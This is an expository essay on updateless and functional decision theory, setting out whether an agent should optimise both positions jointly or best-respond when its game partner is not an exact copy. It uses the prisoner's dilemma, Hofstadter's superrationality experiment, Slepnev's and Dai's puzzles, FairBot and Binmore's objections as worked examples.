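# Choosing one policy for both players when the players are not identical

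## Choosing one policy for every position

According to updateless decision theory (UDT), a rational agent should follow the policy that looked best before it made its observations. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. Wei Dai proposed the core of the theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, and there is now a small literature of posts and papers about it.

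The theory is clearest when several copies of one agent act in the same situation. The copies run the same algorithm, so the agent chooses a policy for all of them and can pick whatever combination of actions serves them best. Most partners are not exact copies. Two programs may share nearly all their reasoning but differ in a few lines, and two people may think alike about most things but disagree about one. Writers in this field disagree about what an agent should do in such cases, and their disagreement starts from elementary game theory.

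### Games, best responses and the prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A position is a role in the game, such as "player 1" or "guard", together with what the player in that role observes. A player's best response is an action that gives that player the highest payoff when the other players' actions are fixed. A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium when every player's action is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own action.

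The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, with these payoffs (player 1's first):

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore the best response to either action, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

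This argument varies one player's action while holding the other's fixed, which is harmless when nothing connects the two players. But if both are runs of one deterministic program on identical inputs, two of the four cells are impossible, and the program's only options are 3 for each player or 1 for each. In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Armstrong calls the decisions of such copies "linked" and adopts the principle that only the outcomes the link leaves possible should matter to the choice. Armstrong anticipates that causal decision theorists, who judge an action solely by what it causes, may object that linked decisions bring in evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates about the world. Armstrong suggests the reply that any agent, including a causal one, would want other agents and its own future copies to behave this way.

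In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares defend a close relative of UDT. Functional decision theory (FDT) holds that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. The agent therefore imagines its decision function returning different outputs, which can sound absurd because a function has only one output for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theory has the same oddity, since it has a deterministic agent imagine taking different actions when it can take only one. The supposition FDT requires, that a fixed computation returns an output it may not in fact return, is called a logical counterfactual.

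Not everyone accepts that agents who reason this way choose well, even when they end up richer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a puzzle in which a predictor has already filled two transparent boxes. Almost everyone who takes only one box leaves with a million dollars, while most of those who take both leave with a thousand. Schwarz still considers taking both rational. On that view, an agent's success over many such cases does not measure its rationality.

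### UDT 1 and the choice of an action

The first version of UDT, now known as UDT 1, selects one action at a time. Dai described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on 13 August 2009, before it was called "updateless" (*Timeline of decision theory*). The agent has access to its own source code S and to an input X, a string holding all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z. Any program that runs S on X would then get Y back, and its later steps would depend on that.

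Dai then extends the idea to programs that never run S. If a different subroutine S′ always gives the same output as S, the choice of an output for S bears on every program that contains S′. The post also mentions an S′ that agrees with S only on some inputs. Later writers call this kind of link logical dependence, meaning that supposing one computation's output changes what one should suppose about another's, without any causal influence between them. The theory therefore included the partly similar partner from its first statement, but it lacked a method for working out how strong the link is. Dai assigned that job to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and left its workings as an open problem.

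McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule out exactly. The agent cares about a list of programs, which together represent the world as it might be. Let E be an execution history, a full record of how those programs run, and let U(E) be the agent's utility for it. The mathematical intuition M supplies a probability M(X, Y, E) that E would be the history if the algorithm returned Y on X. The expected utility of an output is then

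EU(X, Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over all histories E. On receiving X, the agent returns the Y with the highest value.

In this procedure, the agent never discards the worlds that its observation seems to rule out. Dai illustrates this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a stock character in this literature who predicts agents reliably, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and stops caring about tails will refuse. A UDT 1 agent counts both branches. If it starts with $100 and Omega never errs, refusing leaves it with $100 either way, while paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, so it pays.

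UDT 1 also handles the prisoner's dilemma between copies with identical inputs. Both copies get 3 if it returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect".

### Two copies with two numbers

In February 2010 Dai reported a case that UDT 1 gets wrong. Omega copies an agent and gives each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Each copy then chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each receives $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

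To evaluate A, the copy that sees "1" has to know what S(1) = A implies about S(2), the output of the same code on the other number. If it supposes that the outputs match, then choosing either option implies that the other copy chooses the same one, so both options appear to be worth nothing. If it supposes that the outputs differ, A and B both appear to be worth $10, so it is indifferent and may as well take A. But the copy that sees "2" reasons the same way and also takes A, so the outputs match, contrary to the supposition, and both copies get nothing.

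UDT 1 can succeed in this game if M is chosen to suit. Suppose copy 1 is certain that its twin will pick B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that its twin will pick A whatever copy 2 does. Both beliefs come true and both copies are paid, but the mirror-image beliefs would work equally well. One can narrow the choice of M without assuming the answer by requiring its predictions to be certain, correct about what will happen, and correct about what would happen if only one copy's output changed. In this game, those conditions eliminate every M that loses. They leave two that win, corresponding to the game's two equilibria without randomisation, and the copies still need to have the same one. The conditions also bring back the assumption that the other copy's output stays fixed while one's own varies, which favours defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

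Slepnev's *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* shows that the problem can arise without a tie like the one between A and B. In its example, an experimenter puts Alice and Bob in separate rooms and tells each of them which of two buttons to press. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100. If neither obeys, they win nothing. On Slepnev's reading, a UDT 1 agent looks for a provable statement of the form "if all my instances that receive this observation take this action, I get this much". Alice, hearing "press 1", cannot easily prove such a statement, because the payoff also depends on Bob, who may have heard "press 2". The defect is that UDT 1 evaluates its response to each observation separately, although the payoff depends on its responses to two.

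Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, puts the observation aside at first. The agent lists every mapping from inputs to outputs that it might implement, evaluates each mapping as a whole, and only then looks up its own input in the winner. With two inputs and two options there are four mappings:

| Mapping | Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A | $0 |
| f2 | B | B | $0 |
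| f3 | A | B | $10 |
| f4 | B | A | $10 |

Mappings f3 and f4 tie, and the agent takes whichever comes first in its list. Both copies run the same code, so both have the same list and settle on f3. The copy with number 1 outputs A, the copy with number 2 outputs B, and each collects $10. A copy that tossed a coin instead could expect only $5. In McAllister's notation the quantity to maximise is now

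EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where f is an entire mapping, and the calculation involves no input. The agent uses its observation only to find its place in a plan that it has already chosen. The price is a longer search: k actions and m possible observations give k to the power m mappings, so two actions and ten observations already make 1,024.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), call this method policy selection and give a general argument for it. An agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations when the best policy requires that, but an agent that conditions on its observations cannot always act as if it were selecting policies. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, but they left it out of their paper for ease of exposition because, as far as they could tell, the difference matters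 only in multi-agent dilemmas. Slepnev found the omission mystifying, and it is unfortunate for anyone interested in two players who are not identical, since all of their dilemmas are multi-agent.

### What makes an exact copy easy

An exact copy is a player running the same algorithm with the same preferences, so that equal inputs give equal outputs. Return to the prisoner's dilemma and let the copies receive different inputs, "player 1" and "player 2". Before learning its seat, the agent thinks it equally likely to occupy either one. It has four policies:

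| Policy | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both seats | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect in both seats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate as player 1, defect as player 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Defect as player 1, cooperate as player 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The agent picks the first row. This is joint optimisation, which means choosing the actions of both positions together as outputs of one policy. Against an exact copy, it is ordinary maximisation by a single agent. *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts this as "You're all your copies at once". One algorithm goes down one list with one utility function, and there is no second chooser whose behaviour the agent must forecast.

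The phrase "same preferences" matters more in that definition than it may seem to, because copies running the same code can still have conflicting aims. If the agent, on learning it is player 1, comes to care only about player 1's payoff, it likes the last row best, at 4, while its copy in the other seat likes that row least. UDT prevents this by attaching utility to whole histories and fixing it in advance, so learning one's seat doesn't change what one wants. In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai concedes that this assumes the difficulty away. Humans do seem to have indexical values, meaning preferences that refer to "me" or "now", and Dai lists how to handle them among the theory's open problems.

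When the players share one utility function, joint optimisation needs less justification than UDT first gave it. Slepnev points out that the best joint policy is then a Nash equilibrium, because if one player could gain by departing from it, everyone would gain, and the policy would not have been the best. Each player can therefore adopt it independently, provided the others are rational enough to do the same. The argument applies to Dai's two-number problem once the players have a common way to break ties, but not to the prisoner's dilemma, where the players assign different utilities to the same outcome. Slepnev thinks decision theory should cover only players with a shared utility function and leave the rest to bargaining.

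When introducing the repair, Dai claimed only that it is straightforward where "every agent already has the same source code and preferences", and was pessimistic about other agents. The hope had been that agents who each pursue their own preferences, while taking logical correlations into account, would reach an outcome that is good and fair for all. Dai wrote that this problem "may be unsolvable", because such correlations had just proved too weak to coordinate a single agent with itself. Dai tentatively suggested working from the top down instead, by specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and finding a way to get them to join.

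Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* suggests why an updateless agent's success with its copies does not extend to other agents. An updateless agent chooses from behind a veil of ignorance, using only its prior beliefs. Its copies are behind the same veil because they have the same prior. Separate agents may have different priors, and since each has put aside what it has learned, neither is in a good position to find out what the other's prior is.

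### How a partner can differ from a copy

Players can be "not identical" in several ways, and a pair may differ in one way but not the others. The most literal difference is in their code. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs whose text matches its own, does well among its duplicates. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) describes such equilibria as extremely fragile, because cooperation collapses if someone in another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot. Yet the two programs may follow the same idea, and programs with different text may even agree on every input, as S and S′ do in Dai's first post. In other cases, a small difference in code matters a lot. If one player in the two-number problem lists f4 before f3, the copy with number 1 follows f3, the copy with number 2 follows f4, both output A, and neither is paid.

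Players can also run the same code in different roles, with different actions open to them, as a guard and a visitor do. UDT 1.1 handles this by treating the role as another observation for the policy to cover. Players in matching roles can still differ in their labels. They may have different names for their moves or, as in a variant of Dai's puzzle, receive symbols with no natural order instead of 1 and 2. Players can also differ only in their preferences. Dai posed a game for two such agents in which matching choices give them nothing, and the two ways of choosing differently give them 4 and 5 or 5 and 4. Each agent prefers a different one of the two good outcomes, and Dai could find no principled way for them to settle on either.

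Two players may share only part of their reasoning. They may agree on some inputs but not others, or use the same method from different starting beliefs. Even two runs of one program can give different outputs if one has more computing time. The problem is harder still for humans. A UDT agent can in principle treat its correlation with another agent as a well-defined mathematical problem about source code and input strings, but humans, as Dai notes, have neither to work with.

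These cases have three competing answers. Under joint optimisation, the agent reasons as it would with an exact copy, works out the best pair of actions for the two positions and plays its own half. Under best response, the agent predicts what its partner will do, treats that prediction as fixed and takes the best action against it, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting. The third answer is to weight the two. The agent assigns a probability p, the copy weight, to its partner's choice matching its own because both come from the same reasoning, and chooses between joint optimisation and best response based on the size of p.

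## The case for optimising both positions jointly

An agent paired with an exact copy of itself can count on its partner to play the other half of the best joint policy, because the same code produces both halves. Supporters of joint optimisation need a different reason to expect this when the partner is not an exact copy. The oldest of the several reasons they have offered relies only on the players' rationality.

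### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprinted a magazine column from June 1983 about a one-round prisoner's dilemma he had run among twenty friends. The friends could not consult one another. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would therefore earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

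Hofstadter thought the right answer was C. All twenty players face the same problem with the same information, and he meant them to use reasoning alone. If valid reasoning leads to an answer, it leads everyone to the same one, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Perfect reasoners would then either all choose C or all choose D. Each player gets $57 if everyone chooses C and $19 if everyone chooses D, so each should choose C.

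The argument has to hold even if the other nineteen answers are already in sealed envelopes. Hofstadter imagines that the envelopes contain answers to the division problem, and that a child who has written 49 notices the mistake and corrects it to 39. The child should now expect the other envelopes to contain 39 as well, even though the correction didn't change them. Similarly, a player who reasons to D should expect the other players to have chosen D too, and so can't expect to profit from their choosing C.

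The case for joint optimisation requires more than rational players. Each must also rely on the others to be rational, and to rely on everyone else in turn, and so on without end. Hofstadter calls such a group of reasoners superrational. Senci (2021) infers that superrationality is a relational property, so nobody can have it alone. To act on the argument, an agent therefore needs to know something about its partner as well as the game.

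Superrational players may also randomise. If both players in a two-person version of Hofstadter's game cooperate with probability r, each expects to earn 1 + 3r − r², which is highest at r = 1, so certain cooperation is still best. In other games, randomising helps. Hofstadter describes an offer of a billion dollars to whichever of twenty people replies, if exactly one does. If all reply or none does, nobody is paid. The best common rule is for each to reply with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins. This approach leaves out differences between the players, which matter in Dai's two-number problem because the copies do better by using their different numbers than by tossing coins.

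Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated. Each defector received $43 and each cooperator $15. Several defectors gave the best-response argument directly. Sidney Nagel reasoned that his choice could not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed. Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's view. He noticed he was inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and inferred that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting against such a group would pay him about three times as much. Until that last step he had used his own mind as a sample of the others' minds, but he did not expect them to make the same calculation.

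The cooperators did not reason alike either. One tossed a coin, and another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector. So an agent that relied on superrationality in this group would have been wrong about most of its partners. Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed how rational the players were. That might have changed some answers, but it would also have made the group less like the people an agent usually meets.

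The argument faces a difficulty even for perfect reasoners. A causal decision theorist can agree that they will all give the same answer but maintain that the answer is D. Hofstadter accepts that the reasoning reinforces itself whichever answer a player reaches. To get from "we will all answer alike" to "we should all answer C", a player has to compare the case where C is the rational answer with the case where D is, although only one of these cases can be possible. This comparison requires a logical counterfactual, as functional decision theory does. Someone who rejects logical counterfactuals will not be persuaded by the symmetry of the game.

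Hofstadter did not publish a full theory, and his examples are all symmetric. One way to go further is Fourny's (2017) Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, in which the players' strategies must hold up when the players know one another's strategies and rationality in every possible world. Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium and that it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. In symmetric games it coincides with Hofstadter's answer. Some games have no such equilibrium, and for those the theory offers no guidance.

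### When all the players want the same thing

Slepnev's argument in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* requires much less of the players' reasoning and more of their goals. Suppose that n players share one utility function and one prior. Let U(s₁, …, sₙ) be the expected utility when player i follows policy sᵢ. It is the same number for everyone. Let s\* be a joint policy that makes U as large as possible, which must exist if there are finitely many policies. If player i switches to some other policy sᵢ′ while the rest keep to s\*, the result is still one of the joint policies over which U was maximised, so

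U(sᵢ′, s\*₋ᵢ) ≤ U(s\*),

where s\*₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's part of s\*. Player i does not gain by switching. The same goes for every other player, so s\* is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof doesn't refer to anyone's code. Slepnev first concluded that an agent can use UDT unilaterally in such games. In the version Slepnev gives during the discussion, a player follows the Nash equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, choosing the simplest if several tie, and keeps to it however the player's beliefs change during the game. The other players must also have no incentive to cheat. Slepnev had told people for years that nobody could use UDT in real life because it required proving detailed theorems about other people's minds, which this version doesn't require.

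Slepnev thinks it is a good sign that the argument excludes the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation in that game requires a safeguard against cheating, and therefore the detailed theorems. But the argument extends to some games where players have different utility functions, specifically those where a group of players can together give every member their highest possible payoff. An example is the stag hunt, which has two equilibria, one better for both players and one safer if the other player is unreliable.

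Slepnev uses two button games to show what joint optimisation does and does not contribute. In the matching game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons. They both win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. In the obedience game, described in the previous section, an experimenter tells each of them which button to press.

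The obedience game has a single equilibrium. Alice's obedience raises the prize from $100 to $500 if Bob obeys, and from nothing to $100 if he disobeys. Any partner who understands the rules will obey, so Alice can play her half of the joint policy without knowing how Bob thinks.

The matching game has two equilibria. If Bob presses button 2 with probability q, pressing 2 is worth 200q to Alice and pressing 1 is worth 100(1 − q), so button 2 is better only if q is above one third. Slepnev's theorem establishes that "both press 2" is an equilibrium, but not that Bob is playing it. In Slepnev's view, UDT 1.1 only makes more equilibria reachable and was never meant to choose among them. UDT 1 can already solve the matching game, since both players receive the same observation. A respondent to the post disputes this, arguing that UDT 1 succeeds there only by assuming that Alice's and Bob's choices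 are suitably correlated, and that it has no mechanism for inferring this in general.

The main objection to acting alone, also from the same discussion, is that a unilateral choice can leave the players in a poor equilibrium, as in a stag hunt. One of the discussion's examples is a problem posed by Psy-Kosh, a LessWrong user. An organiser tosses a fair coin and secretly appoints "deciders" from a group of ten people, one on heads and nine on tails. Each decider says "yea" or "nay" without knowing how the coin fell. If every decider says nay, a charity receives $700. If every decider says yea, it receives $1,000 on tails but only $100 on heads. If they disagree, it receives nothing. All ten want the charity to get as much as possible.

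Before the coin falls, the expected donation is $700 if everyone says nay and $550 if everyone says yea, so the joint optimum is nay. But if the other nine have all settled on yea, a tenth person who joins them keeps the expected donation at $550, while one who says nay usually causes a disagreement on tails and lowers it to $130. Being the only one to follow the best joint policy therefore costs the charity $420 on average, even though everybody has the same goal. Slepnev accepted the correction that an agent in these games is "justified in assuming" that the others use UDT, which is a weaker claim than saying the agent doesn't need that assumption, and remained very unsure about the whole idea.

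The payoffs determine how strong the justification has to be. Hofstadter describes a game invented by his friend Bob Wolf, in which twenty former classmates each decide whether to push a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but a single push leaves those who refrained with nothing. Refraining is worthwhile only if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is more than one in ten. If they decide independently, each must refrain with a probability of at least about 89%. Hofstadter would refrain without hesitation, while Wolf would push even if he knew that the others were logicians.

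Hofstadter worried about what he calls reverberant doubt. A player suspects that one of the others may waver, wavers a little too, realises that everyone is probably wavering for the same reason, and ends up pushing. A 1% doubt about each of the other nineteen players still leaves an 83% chance that they all refrain, so a small doubt is no reason to push unless the players also expect one another to magnify it. Similar reasoning can lead them to expect this, so a resemblance between players does not always help them coordinate.

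### Mutual prediction in place of shared code

Slepnev's argument cannot deal with players who have something to gain by cheating. In an exchange with Dai, Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the early discussions of UDT, proposed the more general idea that two players' decisions depend on each other through mutual prediction, not shared code. Suppose that players A and B each decide by working out what the other will do. B's reasoning then contains a model of A, even if B's code looks nothing like A's. If A's algorithm had returned a different output, an accurate B would have predicted that output and might have acted differently. On this view, an exact copy is a partner that is very easy to predict. The idea would also help two instances of one UDT agent with unequal computing time, which could not rely on running identical calculations.

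Dai objected that Nesov had given no mechanism, and one is needed. If A simulates B, and B simulates A simulating B, neither calculation finishes. If A instead finishes predicting B's action and then picks the best response to it, A defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Prediction can support cooperation only if each player makes its move conditional on the other's and the other can tell. This is hard when the players are uncertain about each other's code, because neither knows which of many possible partners to condition on.

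LaVictoire, Barasz and colleagues (2014) show how players that are not identical can cooperate in one special case, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier constructions needed the programs to be identical or nearly so, but the agents in this paper can differ and still reach mutual cooperation at a Nash equilibrium. The simplest is FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

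Two FairBots written by different people avoid the endless regress because of Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making P true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove P, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

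This answers Dai for programs that can read each other's source code and trust the same proof system. It does not help two people, or two programs that cannot inspect each other. It also leaves open which cooperative outcome to aim for when there are several. Slepnev had predicted that this line of research would produce a "zoo of solutions" with no unique best one, and says that it did.

### Players who want different things

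When the players' preferences differ, there is no single utility function U to maximise. An agent can try to construct one by merging the two players' utilities. It then scores every joint policy, picks the one with the highest score and plays its own half. The obvious way to merge the utilities is a weighted sum, w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂, where w lies between 0 and 1. A theorem of Harsanyi's supports this choice by showing that, when the players share a prior, a policy that is Pareto-optimal for them maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

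The theorem does not choose w. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, the scores are:

| Joint policy | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4w |
| Player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects | 0 | 4 | 4(1 − w) |

Mutual cooperation has the highest score when w is between 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose player 1 thinks 0.8 is the right weight for its own utility. It gives the third row a score of 3.2 and defects. If player 2 favours itself to the same degree, it gives the fourth row 3.2 and also defects. Each ends up with 1, even though both have optimised the two positions jointly.

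Telling the players to weight each other equally does not help, because utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying all of one player's utilities by ten does not change that player's preferences, but it can change which joint policy has the largest sum. The players would first have to agree on a common scale, and that choice already favours one of them. The Nash bargaining solution avoids this problem by maximising the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Rescaling a player's utilities does not change which outcome has the largest product. With mutual defection as the fallback, the solution selects mutual cooperation in this game.

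Joint optimisation still cannot settle every case. In Dai's game for two agents with different preferences, one good outcome gives the agents 4 and 5, the other gives them 5 and 4, and they get nothing if they fail to coordinate. The product of their payoffs is 20 in both good outcomes, so maximising it does not choose between them. A fair lottery between the two would give each agent 4.5 on average and raise the product to 20.25, but both agents would need to see the same coin toss. If each tosses its own coin, they choose alike only half the time, and each expects 2.25.

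The players could also leave the choice to an outside device. Participants in the discussion of Slepnev's post considered cooperative oracles, hypothetical devices that give players probabilities about one another's actions and steer them to a Nash equilibrium close to the best available for all of them. Such an oracle would get two players to cooperate in a stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. Slepnev thinks an oracle could achieve more there only if it had a "will of its own" that pulled the players toward Pareto-optimal outcomes. The oracle would then contain the merging rule, which someone would still have to choose.

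The proposal to score joint policies therefore works if the players already agree on how to resolve conflicts between them. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* gives reasons to doubt that they will. Updateless agents with different priors may adopt very different policies and miscoordinate, much as agents do when they insist on different notions of fairness. Its author had read no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would converge on sufficiently compatible beliefs or ideas of fairness. UDT has no bargaining rule of its own, and Dai writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that game theory under UDT is generally more confusing than anything causal decision theorists have to face.

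### Committing without seeing the other player's policy

UDT makes it awkward for an agent to try to escape these problems by finding out which rule its partner follows and adopting the same one, as Demski explains in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. When two updateless agents meet, it is as if each had to write down its policy without seeing the other's. Players who follow other decision theories also move at the same time, but they can use experience to guess what the other will do.

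Choosing early can be an advantage against a partner that responds to observations. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. An updateless driver can commit to going straight, and a partner who knows this does best to swerve. If both drivers are updateless, each wants to commit first but also wants its commitment to take account of how the other will react. Demski describes the result as a race to make the most uninformed decision. Choosing a whole policy also takes more thought than choosing one action, and the race leaves less time for it.

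Demski suspects that players need to learn which equilibrium they are in. They might learn by playing repeatedly, or by imagining repeated play before a single real game. But according to a family of results called the folk theorem, repeated games have a very large number of equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation becomes one equilibrium among many, so the game is more like a stag hunt.

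This matters for the joint optimiser, which works out a policy for both positions but controls only one. Unless its partner is a copy, the agent has to predict whether the partner has reached the same joint policy, and UDT requires it to commit before using evidence that could help it predict this. Demski tentatively suggests that agents learn to be updateless, building their starting point from experience so that it reflects the possibilities accurately. Starting points built this way seem more likely to match, although Demski leaves open whether the approach would help separate agents coordinate.

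## The case for best response to a different player

Supporters of best response begin from the fact that an agent controls only its own position. If a different algorithm occupies the other seat, its policy is part of the agent's circumstances, and the agent should predict it and choose the best answer. On this view, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has it, "We don't need a new decision theory for games." The other player's possible actions are simply the unknown states in an ordinary decision problem. The expected utility of an action a is

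EU(a) = Σ P(b) · U(a, b),

where the sum runs over the partner's possible actions b. The probability P(b) does not depend on a, so the agent's own choice is no evidence about its partner's.

Best response to a different player has some appeal even when both players want the same thing. In Slepnev's matching game, the players win $200 if both press button 2 and $100 if both press button 1. Suppose Alice knows that Bob always presses button 1. "Both press 2" is still the best joint policy, but they win nothing if Alice follows it and $100 if she presses 1 to match Bob.

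### The dominance argument

In the prisoner's dilemma, a best responder doesn't need to predict what its partner will do. Let q be the probability that the partner cooperates. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1. Defecting therefore earns 1 more on average, whatever q is. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation.

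*Structures of interaction and theories of practical rationality* attributes the underlying principle, that it is rational to maximise one's own expected utility, to most economists and some philosophers, and counts the game theorist Ken Binmore among its leading defenders. In *Game Theory*, Binmore (2007) derives dominance from the meaning of the payoffs, which record what a player would choose when facing a decision alone. Writing 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for cooperating means that Alice would defect if she knew Bob had cooperated. Writing 1 for defecting against a defector and 0 for cooperating means that she would also defect if she knew he had defected. She would defect in either case, so she doesn't need to know which he chose. Someone who objects that Alice would cooperate if she knew Bob had cooperated is giving her different payoffs, and so describing a different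 game.

In his review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore calls the symmetry argument for cooperation the "Symmetry Fallacy" and attributes it to the psychologist Anatole Rapoport. It is essentially Hofstadter's argument for superrationality. Binmore objects that comparing only mutual cooperation with mutual defection assumes that Bob copies whatever Alice does. Bob is rational and one of his two actions is irrational, so he would not take that action just because Alice did. If the rational action is to defect, Bob defects, and Alice gets 0 by cooperating.

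Binmore argues that if the players' choices are correlated at all, the players are not choosing independently and so are not playing the prisoner's dilemma. His argument applies even to the weaker symmetry claim that the players will probably match. He accepts that the symmetry argument would be correct for genetically identical twins if the question were which inherited behaviour best promotes their fitness, but he says this is a one-player game.

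Binmore finds the same mistake in a common argument for voting. A voter may have 10,000 like-minded citizens, but they won't stay at home just because that voter does. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he recalls that his mother used to ask what would happen if everybody behaved as he did, and answers, "I am not everybody; I am just me."

The objection is strong against anyone who infers cooperation from rationality alone, but weaker against UDT. Alice is rational too, so comparing her options already requires her to suppose that she takes an action she won't take. The disagreement is about whether she should also suppose that Bob's action changes with hers. Binmore's definition of the game keeps Bob's action fixed. A UDT agent facing its own copy can accept that definition, conclude that it is playing some other game, and cooperate.

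### Exploiting bad play

Binmore's other complaint concerns partners who reason badly. In a passage from *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) that LaVictoire and colleagues quote, he argues that a player must be able to consider that its opponents reason differently from itself. Otherwise it resembles a bridge expert who usually loses, but explains that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had played correctly too. He concludes that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents." A superrational player among Hofstadter's friends would have been in the expert's position, because it would have collected $15 rather than the $57 it would have received if everyone had reasoned the same way.

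In a repeated game, a player can exploit weak partners and still cooperate with copies of itself. Binmore's review describes a strategy called TAT-FOR-TIT, which defects until its partner defects, then cooperates until its partner defects again. With the payoffs above, it earns 4 in every round against a partner that always cooperates. Two copies of it defect in the first round, earning 1 each, then cooperate in every later round, earning 3 each.

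Binmore cites long evolutionary simulations by Probst in which "mean machines" of this type eventually displaced strategies that open by cooperating. The opening defection tests the partner. A one-round game has no time for a test, so a player who wants to exploit bad partners and cooperate with good ones has to know beforehand which kind it faces.

### Two groups of best responders

Causal decision theorists best-respond to everyone, including exact copies. Lewis explains why in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one containing a thousand. By the time the agent chooses, the million is either there or not, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Lewis holds that the prisoner's dilemma is two such problems side by side. Each prisoner can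 get a thousand by defecting, while the million depends on the other prisoner, whose choice the first cannot influence. Lewis therefore considers defecting rational.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* cites Gibbard, Harper, Joyce and Lewis as philosophers who think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy in a one-shot game. On their view, defecting is therefore still rational if the partner's code is different.

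*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) also recommends defecting, but in a case that doesn't involve copies. Alice and Sue are embezzling from their employer. Neither knows much about how the other makes decisions, they will never be in this situation again, and neither can retaliate later. Readers can accept that Alice and Sue should defect without accepting what Lewis says about twins.

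Defenders of UDT and FDT say an agent should cooperate with an exact copy and best-respond only where it finds no dependence between the two choices. In a dilemma from *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), two FDT agents cooperate and get 7 each, while two causal agents defect and get 4 each. An FDT agent defects against a causal agent, as another causal agent would.

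Soares thinks that many people who have heard of these theories overlook the fact that such agents sometimes defect, and imagine that they are naturally friendly to one another. In Soares's account, they cooperate only when cooperating gets them more of what they want. If someone fills both of Newcomb's boxes regardless of what the agent is going to do, an FDT agent takes both. For the same reason, it defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. With a real predictor of accuracy p, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p dollars on average and taking both is worth 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000, so taking one box is better whenever p exceeds 0.5005. The prediction therefore has to depend on the agent's choice to some degree, but at these stakes a very weak dependence is enough.

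Soares allows an exception that depends on which partners the agent expects to meet. Suppose that 10% of them are cooperate-rocks and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with both them and the rocks. An agent that cooperates with everyone earns 3 each time. An agent that defects against rocks earns 4 from them, but the other partners then defect, so its average is 1.3 at best. Cooperating with rocks is better as long as they make up less than two thirds of the partners. The agent is still best-responding, but it is choosing a policy for the whole population instead of a separate action for each partner.

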